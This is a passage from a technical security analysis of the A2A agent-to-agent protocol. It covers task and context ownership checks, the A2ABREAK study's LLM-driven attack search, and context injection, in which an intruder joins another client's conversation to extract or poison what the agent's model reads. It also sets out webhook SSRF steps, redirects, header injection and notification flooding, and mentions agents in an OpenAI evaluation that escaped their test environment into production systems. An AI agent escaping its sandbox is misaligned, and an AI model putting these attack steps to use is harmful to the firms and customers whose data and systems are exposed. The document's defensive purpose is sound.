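- A webhook config has an ID of its own. If the server checks the Task ID but then loads the config by config ID alone, the competitor can name its own task together with the manufacturer's config, and the check passes. The server has to search for the config within the permitted task.
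- The specification doesn't mark the Task ID as mandatory in a request to create a config. In the code that kabir proposed, the check ran only if the request contained a Task ID, and ehsavoie asked whether a request without one would get through. A server should reject such a request instead of skipping the check.
- The specification recommends that servers use the tasks listed in `referenceTaskIds` to understand a message. The competitor could start a task of its own, list the Halden task there and ask for a summary. The server therefore has to run the owner check on every ID in the message.

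Some organisations want colleagues to share tasks. The server can then search for tasks belonging to any owner the caller may act for, and it can separate the right to read a task from the right to change it. For example, a colleague with a dashboard needs to read the Halden task but not cancel it. Adding a webhook should require the right to change the task, because the webhook sends the results to an address the owner may not control.

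### ListTasks: recovery and enumeration

ListTasks helps a client that has lost its records. If the purchasing agent's database fails on Monday night, the agent can ask for all tasks updated since Monday morning, or only for those waiting for input. The server returns up to 100 tasks per page, most recently updated first, and includes artifacts only if the client asks for them. The purchasing agent finds the Halden task, registers a new webhook if necessary and continues.

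The same operation can undo the benefit of unguessable IDs. If a server with 10,000 tasks doesn't limit the list to the caller's tasks, the competitor can collect every ID in 100 requests, and every report too if it asks for artifacts.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52870* describes a flaw in MCP's official Python library, versions 1.23.0 to 1.27.1. On servers with an experimental task feature enabled, any connected client could list all tasks, then read their results or cancel them. It could also remove queued questions before the intended client saw them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) dates the advisory to 16 July, and version 1.27.2 fixes the flaw.

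MCP's current task extension has no list operation, which its text describes as a protection against leaks. This prevents enumeration but does not stop an intruder who already has a task ID. It also means that a client that loses its task IDs loses its work, as A2A clients did before version 1.0. For work that lasts days, offering a list operation, as A2A now does, seems better, provided that the server limits the list correctly.

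Even if the server filters the tasks, its reply can reveal them through `totalSize`, the number of tasks before the server divides them into pages. If the server counts first and filters afterwards, the competitor can request the tasks in context `ctx-20d4`, receive an empty list with a total of 1, and learn that the conversation exists. By repeating the request with a filter for the task's state, it can also learn from the total when the Halden task pauses and when it completes. Google's automated reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, raised a concern about such a count in kabir's proposal.

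The order of filtering and paging also matters. If a server divides the list into pages before removing other clients' tasks, the pages have gaps that reveal how active those clients are. To prevent this, kabir made the in-memory store filter all tasks before paging, and made the database store keep fetching records until it has a full page that the caller may see. The second method lets developers plug in any permission rule, but it can be slow. If a caller owns three tasks out of a million, the server may have to read most of the table, whereas a database that stores the owner in an indexed column can find those three directly.

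### When many users share one identity

Section 13.1 requires each server to enforce an authorization model but lets the server define it. The model may be based on individual users, roles, projects or organisations. Servers SHOULD document their choice, but the Agent Card has no standard field for it, so a client may have to ask who else can read its tasks.

The choice matters most where several parties share a credential. If the vetting firm issues one API key (a secret string that identifies a customer's software) to the manufacturer, the purchasing agent and the manufacturer's finance agent appear as the same owner. Either can read and cancel the other's tasks, which may be acceptable within one company. But if the manufacturer and its competitor both buy checks through a procurement platform that uses a single key, the vetting firm sees them as one customer. The competitor then passes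 the owner check and can read the Halden report, even though the server follows the specification.

An orchestrator, an agent that takes requests from many users and delegates them to other agents, creates the same problem. As Lotfi and colleagues point out, A2A establishes identity separately for each connection and doesn't pass it on, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. If 200 employees of the manufacturer use one orchestrator, the vetting agent treats all their tasks as the orchestrator's. An employee who learns the ID of a confidential check on a takeover target can ask the orchestrator for the status of that check. The orchestrator calls GetTask with its own valid credentials and receives the report.

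The vetting agent can't prevent this because it has no information about the employees. The orchestrator has to record which employee started which task and apply the owner check before it forwards anything. This check belongs in ordinary program code, not in the instructions to a language model, because a cleverly worded request might cause the model to use another employee's Task ID.

The orchestrator could instead obtain a separate token for each employee, using a standard such as OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, so that the vetting agent can tell the employees apart. This requires the vetting firm to accept identities issued by its customers, and it ties each task to one employee. If the employee who ordered the Halden check leaves before collecting the report, somebody else needs the right to collect it.

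A2A requests also have an optional `tenant` field, which Ghumare describes as an opaque string with no defined format. Clients copy its value from the Agent Card, which is usually public, so the field can direct a request to the right part of a server but can't prove who sent it.

### Task-based access control

An owner check controls who may give an agent instructions about a task, but not what the agent then does with its own permissions. If the vetting agent can buy credit reports for any task, anyone who steers one of its tasks can make it spend money.

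AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, published in August 2026, proposes tying an agent's permissions to the task it is working on. AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity and discovery services for agents. The proposal cites as motivation an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents with a legitimate goal escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narrower permissions wouldn't have prevented the escape, which exploited an unknown software flaw, but they can reduce what an agent can do with the credentials it holds.

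Administrators can already list the tools an agent may use, allow or deny each one, and require a person's approval for some. The software checks these rules at every call, so a change can take effect at the next call instead of when a token expires. However, the rules are set per agent and can't vary by task.

AGNTCY wants to add a short-lived authorization that names the agent, the Task ID, the permitted actions and the resources they may affect. In the supplier check, the manufacturer might approve the purchase of one credit report on the foundry. If the competitor then steered the task towards the trading company, the credit agency would refuse to sell the vetting agent a report on that company. The vetting agent could still look up the trading company in public registers, because those searches need no approval.

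AGNTCY doesn't issue such authorizations yet. The project still has to define their format and validation rules, and connect its approval prompts to A2A's auth-required state. It also proposes that clients declare which operation they want. A2A requests have no field for this, so the receiving agent has to infer the operation from free text, which leaves no definite value to check against a policy. The declaration may only narrow what the client is already allowed to do, because otherwise a client could gain new rights by claiming them.

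Every service the agent calls, such as the credit agency, has to validate the new authorizations, and an agent that doesn't support the declarations will ignore them. Approvals take people's time, and people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading. AGNTCY's existing prompt also blocks the call on a short timer, so it is poorly suited to a two-day task unless the planned connection to A2A's slower auth-required state works.

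AGNTCY reports that, under a working draft of the A2A specification, an approval must not automatically cover later messages on the same task. This protects the manufacturer if an intruder sends a message just after an approval, but in a long task it could also mean approving similar steps again and again. The agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an A2A extension can define when an approval remains valid, but each such exception gives an intruder more opportunity to exploit an earlier approval.

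Task-based access control also depends on the owner check. Anyone who can direct a task can use the permissions tied to its Task ID. If the competitor can send messages to the Halden task, it can still have the vetting agent buy the approved report on the foundry and then read it.

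## Weaknesses that remain when a server follows the specification

An owner check protects tasks, but the vetting agent may also store a whole conversation under the Context ID. The competitor could then learn what the manufacturer said without opening any of the manufacturer's tasks. Lotfi and colleagues, whose A2ABREAK study appeared in September 2026, treat this as a flaw in the specification itself. They looked for attacks that succeed even when every party follows every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard.

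### How the study searched for attacks

Language models did most of the work, and people checked the results between stages:

1. One pass over the specification collected definitions, such as data types and task states. Another collected the sentences containing words like MUST and SHOULD. After merging the two sets and checking them against the source, the authors had 929 statements.
2. From these they built a state machine, a map of the situations an interaction can be in and the events that lead from one to the next. Only 283 statements describe states or transitions, and the others mostly define fields. Without duplicates, the map has 37 states and 76 transitions.
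3. A model searched the map for weak points, such as a sensitive transition with no permission check. A further pass then tried to refute each candidate attack by walking through its steps and looking for any rule that would stop it.

Five searches produced 17 candidates, and the refutation pass rejected one. The paper's first three authors reviewed the other 16 and found one duplicate, four attacks that existing rules already prevent, and 11 that they consider real, for a precision of 73.3% (11 of 15 distinct candidates). Automated refutation missed the four invalid attacks, but a person needed only about 15 minutes to check each finding.

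The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all real vulnerabilities that a method finds. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and missed vulnerabilities (FN), the calculation is:

```
F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN) = 22 / (22 + 4 + 0) = 84.6%
```

The F1 score is 84.6% only if the pipeline missed no vulnerabilities. It missed none among its own 17 candidates, because the one it rejected was correctly rejected. The refutation pass therefore discarded nothing real, but the score doesn't measure how many weaknesses the search never proposed. If the specification contained another 11, the F1 score would be 59.5%. To estimate that number, independent experts could search the specification without seeing the pipeline's output, or someone could plant known flaws in a text and count how many the pipeline finds.

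In a test on 14 other protocols for which correct state machines exist, the pipeline recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, with a language model matching equivalent names. If it performed similarly on A2A, the map is missing some transitions, and the search could have missed attacks that use them.

Lotfi and colleagues also gave the specification alone to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in their pipeline, and asked it for attacks. Two runs produced nine candidates, all of which failed the refutation pass. This suggests that the state machine helps, although the pipeline had five runs rather than two. One complete run costs about $41, so repeating the analysis for each new version of A2A would be cheap.

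The study calls itself the first systematic security analysis of A2A, but *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) had already presented six attacks on A2A systems, with a threat model that includes weaknesses in the protocol's logic. The study's newer contribution is deriving attacks from a formal map of the specification.

The paper describes three of its 11 findings in detail, with attack steps, a proposed fix and a formal model for each. The three are context injection, the loss of a user's identity when agents pass work along, and skills that an agent advertises without proof. The paper lists the other eight in a table that gives only a name, a threat category, the property at risk and the relevant sections of the specification. These include revoked streams, concurrent requests, missing time limits and unverified webhook addresses. The paper does not test any of the 11 on a running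 agent and leaves that to future work.

### Joining another client's conversation

The best-developed finding concerns contexts. In the supplier check, the attack would run as follows:

1. By Tuesday evening, context `ctx-20d4` holds the manufacturer's request, the question about the two companies, the answer and the vetting agent's findings so far.
2. The competitor logs in with its own account and sends a message with this Context ID and no Task ID. The message asks for a summary of the conversation.
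3. The server has to reject a message whose Context ID and Task ID don't match. This message has no Task ID, so there is nothing to compare and it passes.
4. The server creates a new task in the context and records the competitor as its owner. Every owner check on this task will now correctly let the competitor in.
5. The vetting agent loads the context's history into its language model, and the competitor receives an answer based on the manufacturer's conversation.
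6. The competitor's message stays in the history. When the manufacturer later orders a check on Halden's parent company in the same context, the model reads that message too. If it said that the buyer no longer needs a sanctions search, the new report may leave one out.

The competitor can repeat this as often as it likes. The manufacturer is unlikely to notice, because a server that filters ListTasks correctly hides the competitor's task from the manufacturer. By contrast, an intruder who writes to the Halden task itself leaves a message in a history that the manufacturer can read.

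In an example from MuleSoft's documentation for its integration software, a client sends the Context ID of an earlier exchange and asks for its own favourite fruit and order number, and the agent returns both from memory. This is ordinary use of a helpful feature, but a server that looked up the memory by Context ID alone would give the order number to anyone who had the ID.

Context IDs leak in much the same ways as Task IDs. Every status update and artifact update must include one. In the HTTP binding, a client that lists a conversation's tasks puts the Context ID in the URL, where access logs record it. A server may also accept Context IDs that clients invent, although the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* advises clients not to invent them unless they know how the server will handle such IDs. Two customers who both choose `project-7` could accidentally end up in the same conversation.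 Tasks no longer have this problem because servers issue their IDs.

The attack fails on a server that keeps no memory between tasks, or that indexes its memory by both the client's identity and the Context ID. Both designs conform to the specification, so although the finding shows that the rules may permit a vulnerable server, not every conforming server is vulnerable.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes a related attack called agent session smuggling, in which a malicious remote agent hides instructions in an ongoing A2A conversation. Checking context ownership wouldn't prevent this, because the remote agent is a legitimate participant.

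### Giving each context an owner

Lotfi and colleagues modelled the problem in Alloy, a language for describing a system as objects and rules. Alloy's analyser searches every arrangement of the objects up to a chosen size for a counterexample, an arrangement that breaks a stated property. Here the property would be that no client receives an answer drawn from a context it has no right to use. The researchers report that their model includes A2A's existing protections and still produces a counterexample, which disappears once they add context ownership.

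A bounded search doesn't prove that the fix works in systems of every size, but two clients and one context are enough to show the attack. The result also depends on which existing protections the model includes. If it had included a rule that servers check access to contexts, the analyser would have found no counterexample.

Their proposed fix has the server bind each Context ID to the authenticated client that created it. The server would have to reject a message from anyone else, without touching the context's contents, unless the owner had authorized that client to take part. A server can do this with one more lookup:

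```
message with a Context ID and no Task ID:
  find the context with this id that the caller owns or may share
  if found: load its history and create the task
  if not found, and the server issues all Context IDs:
    return the same error for unknown and forbidden contexts
  if not found, and clients may choose Context IDs:
    start an empty context, stored under caller AND id
```

The last two branches differ from the paper's proposal, which calls for an authorization error. If a server returned "forbidden" for another client's context but started a new conversation for an unknown ID, the refusal would confirm that the context exists. If the server instead stores client-chosen IDs under the caller's identity, the competitor that sends `ctx-20d4` gets an empty conversation of its own. This also prevents accidental collisions.

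The record of which client owns each context has to survive a restart. In March 2026, amit-raut reported the same weakness in the official Python library in *SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* and proposed an optional check. The code recorded the first client to use a context as its owner and kept this record in memory. Gemini Code Assist, the automated reviewer, warned that another client could take over a context after a restart. The real owner would then be locked out of the conversation.

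The two-account test works for contexts too. The operator uses one account to place an unusual phrase in a context, then uses the other to send that Context ID and ask for the phrase. The operator should also inspect what the server loaded into the model, because it may have included the phrase even if the model's reply does not.

### Does section 13.1 already forbid this?

Lotfi and colleagues say that the authorization rules in section 13.1 cover only task operations. The section's rules for specific operations all concern tasks. Elsewhere, the specification lets a client start a new task in an existing context but doesn't mention who owns that context. On this narrow reading, a server complies with the specification if it checks authorization for every task, even if it never checks authorization for contexts.

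But section 13.1 begins by applying its requirement to all operations that access or list "tasks and other resources". On this broad reading, a stored conversation is a resource, and an answer drawn from someone else's conversation is a result outside the caller's limits. AGNTCY's summary of the section mixes the two readings, referring to task operations in one sentence and to every A2A operation in the next.

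The broad reading fits the text better, since SendMessage is an operation like any other and the duty to check every request has no exception for contexts. Even under this reading, each server defines its own access limits, so a vetting firm could let any customer join any conversation or task and still conform. Lotfi and colleagues describe tasks, unlike contexts, as tied to an authenticated creator, but the specification's task record has no owner field either.

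The disagreement also affects the study's precision. The study counts an attack as a vulnerability only if no existing requirement prevents it, but its pipeline instructions treat a rule that demands an outcome without providing a mechanism as a missing protection. Section 13.1 is arguably such a rule. A reviewer who read it broadly could reject context injection as already forbidden, which would lower the precision from 73.3% to 66.7%.

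Two additions to the specification would settle the matter:

- A server MUST verify that the caller may access a context before it creates a task there or uses the context's stored content.
- Unless the server documents a different policy, only the client that created a context may access it.

If the specification adopted only the first, servers would have to check but could still let everyone pass. Mindgard quotes the equally direct rule that MCP's task extension left out.

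The discussion of amit-raut's proposal suggests that people working on A2A want to leave this choice to developers. On 30 March, mikeas1, a contributor to the library, replied that the protocol doesn't require a context to belong to a single user and that its authorization model is up to the agent's developer. On 24 April, ishymko, a member of the A2A project, explained that the library treats tasks differently because it stores and retrieves them itself, whereas it only passes the Context ID to the developer's code, which can read the caller's identity and separate the data.

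This division of work is reasonable for a library, and some contexts have several legitimate users, such as the members of a project team. But a developer can easily miss the responsibility. In the same comment, ishymko reported fixing bad patterns in some of the project's sample agents, so anyone who copied an earlier sample should check how it stores conversations. Giving each context a default owner, with optional sharing, would allow team conversations and still protect customers whose developer never considered who should have access.

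Lotfi and colleagues told the A2A maintainers about context injection and the loss of identity, and proposed fixes. They write that the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but they don't describe the committee's position or any agreed change. The June 2026 text of the specification has no rule on context owners.

Another item in the study's table concerns approvals that come to cover more than the user intended. A later addition to the specification is relevant to this item. Ghumare, who read the specification on 17 August, reports a rule that the auth-required state doesn't by itself authorize any operation. The addition predates the paper's publication, and Ghumare doesn't connect it to the study.

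### Streams that continue after access ends

The paper gives no attack steps for revoked streams, but the specification's rules show how the problem can arise. A server must authenticate every incoming request, but a stream is a single request with a very long reply, so a server can comply by checking the caller once, when the stream opens.

Suppose the manufacturer lets an outside consultant follow the Halden task, and the consultant subscribes to its updates on Wednesday morning. At noon the manufacturer ends the contract and the vetting firm revokes the consultant's login. The consultant's GetTask calls now fail, but the stream that is already open needs no new request, so it still delivers the finished report that afternoon. The specification even requires the server to send each event to all active streams for the task.

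Section 13.1 could prevent this if each event counts as a result that the server must limit to authorized callers. The specification also recommends that agents be able to revoke credentials, but it doesn't specify what should happen to streams that are already open.

The server can close these streams itself. It needs a list of each account's open streams, so that revoking an account or its right to a task also ends the matching streams. This doesn't conflict with the rule about sending events to all active streams, because a closed stream is no longer active, and closing one must not disturb the others.

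A server that verifies signed access tokens itself, without asking the service that issued them, will accept a revoked token until it expires. Such a server should close each stream by the time its token expires and make the client subscribe again with a new one. With one-hour tokens, a client would open about 48 streams over two days, and a revoked client could listen for at most an hour after revocation. An honest client loses little except any status messages sent between streams.

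### Races between concurrent requests

The study's table also lists a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in concurrent access, in which a server checks a condition, then acts on the result after another request has changed the condition. The paper doesn't specify which requests are involved, but this could happen at several points in a long task.

Suppose two of the manufacturer's employees can steer the Halden task. One answers the vetting agent's question while the other cancels the check. The program handling the answer reads the state as input-required. The program handling the cancellation then sets the state to canceled, but the first program, which has not checked the state again, sets it back to working. The manufacturer believes the check has stopped, but the vetting agent continues and may buy data.

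This outcome breaks the rule that a canceled task can't continue, so the server no longer conforms to the specification. A race fits the study's premise better if both employees answer the question, one naming the foundry and the other the trading company. Both messages can pass the check, and the specification allows a server to accept several messages for an unfinished task. The vetting agent might then start and pay for checks on both companies.

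Permissions can change while a message waits in a queue. If an employee's message waits for ten minutes and an administrator removes the employee's rights after five, a server that checked permissions only on arrival will still carry out the instruction.

A server can prevent the conflicting updates by making the check and the change a single database operation:

```
set state = working, version = 8
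where id = task-b91e and the caller may change the task
  and state = input-required and version = 7
```

If another request changed the task first, no record matches, and the server must reread the task before deciding what to do. For queued work, it should repeat the permission check just before acting.

If a connection fails after the purchasing agent sends its answer, the agent may send the same message again. The specification lets servers use the message ID to recognize the copy but doesn't require it. A server that doesn't check the ID may act on the answer twice.

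Careful database code doesn't prevent a server from accepting an outdated answer. Suppose the vetting agent asks which company to check, and one of two employees answers. The agent then asks whether to include subsidiaries, just as the other employee's late reply to the first question arrives. The task is again waiting for input, so the server may treat that reply as the answer to the new question. An A2A message has no standard field to identify the question it answers. Two agents could agree to put the question's message ID in the reply's metadata, and the server could then reject replies to earlier questions.

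### Interrupted tasks with no time limit

A2A sets no limit on how long a task may wait for input or authorization. This suits work that depends on people, since a manager may need a week to approve a purchase, but it also lets a client leave unfinished work on a server indefinitely.

A malicious client could start tasks that are sure to make the agent ask a question, then never answer it. At one task a minute, which few rate limits would stop, the client would leave 43,200 waiting tasks after 30 days. If each held 2 megabytes of history and files, they would take up about 86 gigabytes. A server that keeps a running process for every waiting task would use much more of its resources.

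The longer an abandoned task waits, the longer the server keeps the webhook address and its secret, and the longer an intruder who can send messages to the task has to answer in the client's place.

Lotfi and colleagues list the missing limit as a threat to availability, but the specification doesn't stop a server from setting its own. It lets an agent reject a task at a later stage if the agent can't or won't proceed, and it recommends rate limits and monitoring for rapid task creation. A server can save the state of a waiting task and release the process, cap the number of waiting tasks per client, and end any task that has waited too long. It should then delete the task's webhook configs.

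The client, however, has no standard way to learn the deadline, because a task record has no expiry field. The purchasing agent can't tell whether it has an hour or a month to answer. The vetting agent can state the deadline in the message with its question, but a program may not parse free text reliably. The two sides could instead agree on a metadata field or an extension for the deadline.

Deadlines matter more when agents delegate to one another. Suppose the vetting agent orders a credit report from a credit agency's agent, which asks for approval. The vetting agent can move its own task to auth-required and pass the request to the purchasing agent, which asks a manager. If the credit agency's agent gives up after one day and the manager approves after three, the approval comes too late, even though every agent followed the specification. To prevent this, each agent would have to pass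 on the shortest deadline it has received, minus the time it needs for its own work.

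## How a client-supplied webhook address can misdirect a server

A company's firewall usually blocks requests from the internet to its internal machines but lets those machines call one another. Many internal dashboards, build systems and databases rely on this and don't ask callers for a password. If a server inside the network will send a request to any address a customer enters, an outsider can enter an internal address and reach these systems through that server, whose requests the firewall allows. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

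Push notifications require a server to send requests to an address the client supplies, and server-side request forgery (SSRF) exploits that ability. Checking that the client owns the task doesn't stop the attack, because an attacker can use its own task.

### From a webhook address to an internal request

Suppose the manufacturer's competitor wants to interfere with the vetting firm's internal systems:

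1. It orders a check on some small company and receives a Task ID.
2. It registers a webhook for this task, but enters the address of a machine on the vetting firm's internal network. It may have seen the machine's name in an error message, or it may guess, since private networks use a few well-known address ranges.
3. The server stores the config. Nothing more happens until the task changes.
4. The task completes, or the competitor cancels it, and the server sends its POST request to the internal machine.
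5. The internal machine treats the request like any other call from the vetting server.

Days can pass between the second step and the fourth, so an address registered on Monday can take effect on Friday night, when fewer people are watching. An engineer looking for the cause may find only a routine cancellation just before the incident.

GitHub's *GHSA-7W64-C3JH-VH86* (2026) describes almost the same sequence in MLRun, a platform for machine-learning jobs. In versions up to 1.11.0, a logged-in user could add a webhook to a run, and the server called it when the run ended. The webhook could point to internal services or to the interface that controls the whole cluster of machines.

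Two other A2A fields can lead to SSRF. A message can link to a file that the server may download, and a malicious Agent Card can contain an address that makes a client send requests into its own network. amit-raut reported the card problem in version 0.3.25 of the official Python library and rated it 9.1 out of 10. In *Prepare URL validation infrastructure for agent card and webhook SSRF protection*, ishymko names card addresses and webhooks as the two places where that library could use URL validation.

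The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires implementations to validate file references to prevent SSRF (a MUST), but only recommends that servers validate webhook addresses (a SHOULD). JMAP, an email protocol that also sends notifications to client-supplied addresses, makes the webhook check a MUST. However, a developer of the mail server Apache James filed an issue acknowledging that the program didn't perform this check, so changing A2A's SHOULD to a MUST wouldn't by itself ensure that servers validate webhook addresses.

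### What the attacker controls

The attacker chooses where the request goes but can't write the whole request.

| Part of the request | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Destination | The attacker, including the port, path and query |
| Authorization header | Mostly the attacker, who supplies the scheme and the credentials |
| Token header | The attacker chooses the value, and the server's software chooses the header's name |
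| Timing | Roughly the attacker, who can answer a question or cancel the task |
| Body | Partly the attacker, through text that the agent repeats |
| Method | The protocol, which always uses POST |
| Format | The protocol, which requires JSON with one of four top-level fields |
| Other headers | The server's software |

The attack is considerably more dangerous when the competitor controls the Authorization header. If an internal tool still has its factory password, the competitor can put that password in the config. It can also use a stolen credential, such as an access token for the vetting firm's internal systems found in a leaked file. If a firewall blocks the competitor from using the token over the internet, a push notification can still deliver it to the right machine.

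Libraries restrict this header somewhat. ADK-Rust's *adk-server 0.9.0*, part of a kit for building agents, always labels the credentials as a Bearer token. Tom F.'s *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* (2026), another Rust library, also supports the Basic scheme, which carries a user name and password.

The attacker can influence the request body through the task by asking the vetting agent to repeat a phrase in its report. The phrase then appears in an artifact update, but the server's software escapes quotation marks and line breaks, so it remains text inside the JSON. Structured data from the attacker could also get through if the agent copies it into an output, but it would be nested several levels deep. An internal service that requires a top-level `action` field would receive `artifactUpdate` instead.

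Another A2A agent is a possible exception. In the HTTP binding, a SendMessage request has a top-level field called `message`, and so does one of the four kinds of notification. If the competitor entered an internal agent's address as the webhook, that agent might treat such a notification as a new instruction. An internal agent that follows the specification would reject it unless the credentials were valid, and a carefully built one would also detect that the message has the role "agent" rather than "user". But an agent whose developer skipped authentication because it was "only internal" would have neither protection.

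The server may also send requests other than POST. *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A* suggests that a server test a new webhook with a GET or OPTIONS request before using it. This helps protect third parties, but a carelessly implemented test lets an attacker use a second HTTP method and get an immediate result.

### Which internal services a POST can harm

A service is most at risk if it acts on the address alone and ignores the body. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, has optional endpoints that reload its configuration or shut it down when they receive a POST request. Many build systems start a job when they receive a POST to a specific address, and homemade administration tools often have similar addresses for clearing a cache or restarting a process. These requests can do damage even if the attacker never sees the reply.

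Retries can make the damage worse. If an internal job takes longer than the server's timeout, the server counts the delivery as failed and sends the request again. One notification could start the same job three or four times.

Services that require a specific request body are safer because they usually reject a push notification as malformed. Some also reject unfamiliar content types. The specification's `application/a2a+json` gives some accidental protection because few other programs accept it, but both Rust libraries lose that protection by sending the ordinary `application/json`. Redis, a data store that reads simple text commands, was once a common SSRF target, but since version 3.2.7 (2017) it has closed the connection when it recognizes an HTTP POST request.

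Cloud metadata services are the best-known target. The large cloud providers run such a service at the address 169.254.169.254, where programs on a virtual machine can obtain temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. A plain push notification can't obtain them:

- Google Cloud requires the header `Metadata-Flavor: Google`.
- Microsoft Azure requires the header `Metadata: true`.
- The current version of Amazon's service requires a PUT request to obtain a session token, then a GET request with that token in a header.

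Amazon's older version, which some machines still allow, answers a GET request without any special header. A POST doesn't meet its requirements, but a redirect can turn it into a GET.

Advisories don't always distinguish between reaching a metadata service and reading data from it. For example, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-2c5x-4jgf-88mj* (2026) warns that webhooks in NocoDB, a tool for building databases, could reach metadata endpoints. But these webhooks send POST requests, so reaching the address wouldn't by itself give an attacker the credentials.

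### Why the attack is usually blind

The internal machine's reply goes to the vetting server. A2A has no operation that passes it on to the client, and the server needs only the status code to know whether delivery succeeded. Security engineers call this blind SSRF. The competitor can cause an action but can't directly read a secret document.

Error messages can reveal part of the reply. If delivery fails, *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* gives the program that uses the library an error containing the last HTTP status code, the connection error or a note about the timeout. If the developer copies this error into the task's status to help customers fix their webhooks, the competitor can read it with GetTask. ADK-Rust is safer because it writes the status code to the server's log and returns only a general failure message.

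GitHub's *GHSA-2QH3-CV3F-WH5H* (2026) reports that OpenMetadata, a data catalogue, returned status codes from webhook calls to internal hosts, so a user could probe the network. A second advisory reports that NocoDB's most detailed logging setting could let an attacker read entire response bodies.

Even without an error message, the time that a delivery takes can give the answer away. By default, *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* makes three attempts, waits one second and then two seconds between them, and gives each attempt 30 seconds:

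| At the internal address | Time until the library finishes |
|---|---|
| A service returns a success code | Almost none |
| A machine refuses the connection or returns an error | About 3 seconds |
| Nothing answers | About 93 seconds |

The competitor could measure this by registering two webhooks on one task, first the internal address and then its own. If the program calls them one after the other, the competitor can infer what happened at the first from the delay at the second. By repeating this with other addresses and ports, it could map the vetting firm's network. The method fails if the program calls all webhooks at the same time. The library refuses private addresses by default, so the competitor would first have to get past that check.

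### Redirects

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the requester to another address. The competitor can therefore register a webhook on its own public server, which passes any check on the registered address, and have that server redirect the notification to an internal machine. The specification's rules on push notifications don't mention redirects.

A redirect can also change the request method. After a 303 redirect, the sender switches to GET and drops the body. Most HTTP libraries do the same after a 301 or 302, but after a 307 or 308 the sender repeats the POST with its body. The competitor can therefore choose either method, and many services that ignore a POST respond to a GET, including Amazon's older metadata service. The reply still goes to the vetting server.

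ADK-Rust checks the registered address once and then hands the request to reqwest, a general HTTP library that follows up to ten redirects by default. ADK-Rust doesn't check the addresses those redirects lead to. Hyper, the library that *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* uses, doesn't follow redirects, so the sender records a redirect as a failed delivery.

Redirects can also leak an honest client's secrets. If the manufacturer moves its webhook to an outside notification service and leaves a redirect at the old address, the vetting server might forward the webhook secret to that service, which was never meant to have it. Many HTTP libraries, including reqwest, drop the Authorization header when a redirect leads to a different host. But they normally forward a secret in a custom header such as `a2a-notification-token`, because nothing identifies that header as sensitive.

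The server's own credentials can leak even without a redirect. *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A* allows a server to obtain an OAuth access token and send it to the webhook. This is safe if the token works only at that webhook, but if the developer reuses a token that also works elsewhere, a malicious client can collect it at its own address. GitHub's *GHSA-8JFR-H5WV-8VHV* (2026) describes this mistake in koku-metrics-operator, which reports usage from computing clusters. By default, the program attached a cluster-wide Red Hat token to requests sent to an address that a user could change.

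### Line breaks in credential fields

Each HTTP header is a line of text that ends with a line break. The server builds the Authorization header from two client-supplied strings, the scheme and the credentials. If the credentials contain a line break and the server copies them unchanged, the text after the break becomes a new header. Engineers call this header injection. The token field carries the same risk.

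Injection would remove several of the limits in the table above. The attacker could add the header that Google Cloud or Azure requires and use a redirect to change the method to GET. With more line breaks, the attacker could also end the headers early and write a new body, or start a second request on the same connection.

To prevent this, *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* rejects line breaks in the scheme, the credentials and the token. Most current HTTP libraries also reject them in any header value, so the risk is greatest in old libraries and in programs that build their own requests. ADK-Rust has no check of its own and relies on reqwest's.

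### Flooding a third party

A malicious client can also aim notifications at an outsider's website. The specification requires the server to attempt delivery to every config, so the number of requests multiplies. With k configs on a task, e events and up to r attempts for each delivery:

```
requests ≤ k · e · r
20 configs × 50 events × 4 attempts = 4,000 requests
```

ADK-Rust makes four attempts by default, one initial request and three retries. The competitor can attach one config to its first message and register the other 19 separately, so its 20 requests can produce 4,000 at the victim. If each notification carried a 1-megabyte artifact, the victim would receive about 4 gigabytes.

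The specification doesn't limit the number of configs per task or prevent them all from using the same address. Its operation for listing configs supports pagination for tasks that have many.

The formula gives a maximum, because a server stops retrying once a delivery succeeds. But an attack would often come close to that maximum, because a website that doesn't implement A2A will probably answer an unexpected POST with an error, prompting the server to retry. A website that slows down under the load also causes more retries.

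The number of events matters just as much and varies widely. A server that reports only important changes, the expected behavior in the 2025 documentation, might send three notifications during a supplier check, for a total of 240 requests instead of 4,000. A server that reports each fragment of a long text as the language model writes it could send far more than 50 notifications.

Whether 4,000 requests do any harm depends on how quickly they arrive. Over two days they average about 83 an hour, which even a small website can handle. If all 50 events occur within ten seconds, ADK-Rust's retries end about seven seconds later, and the website receives about 235 requests a second on average. An attacker could also run a hundred such tasks at once or spread them over several vetting services. The victim would then see traffic from reputable companies whose addresses it might not want to block.

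The specification's safeguards don't fit this attack well. The recommended rate limits normally count the client's requests, and the competitor sends only 20. Clients SHOULD limit the notifications they accept, but the victim isn't a client. One passage makes retries optional and another recommends them. Giving up after repeated failures is only optional (MAY), so a server that never gives up on a failing webhook still conforms.

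Svix, a company that sells webhook software, points out that A2A has no handshake in which the owner of an address confirms that it wants the notifications, so a client can have an agent send them to a victim's address. The test request suggested in the 2025 documentation would be such a handshake, but version 1.0 doesn't require one.

### Evidence from other agent servers

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed an SSRF flaw in their MCP servers. Independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had found all five flaws. Each server took all or part of an address from an agent and sent a request without checking where the address led.

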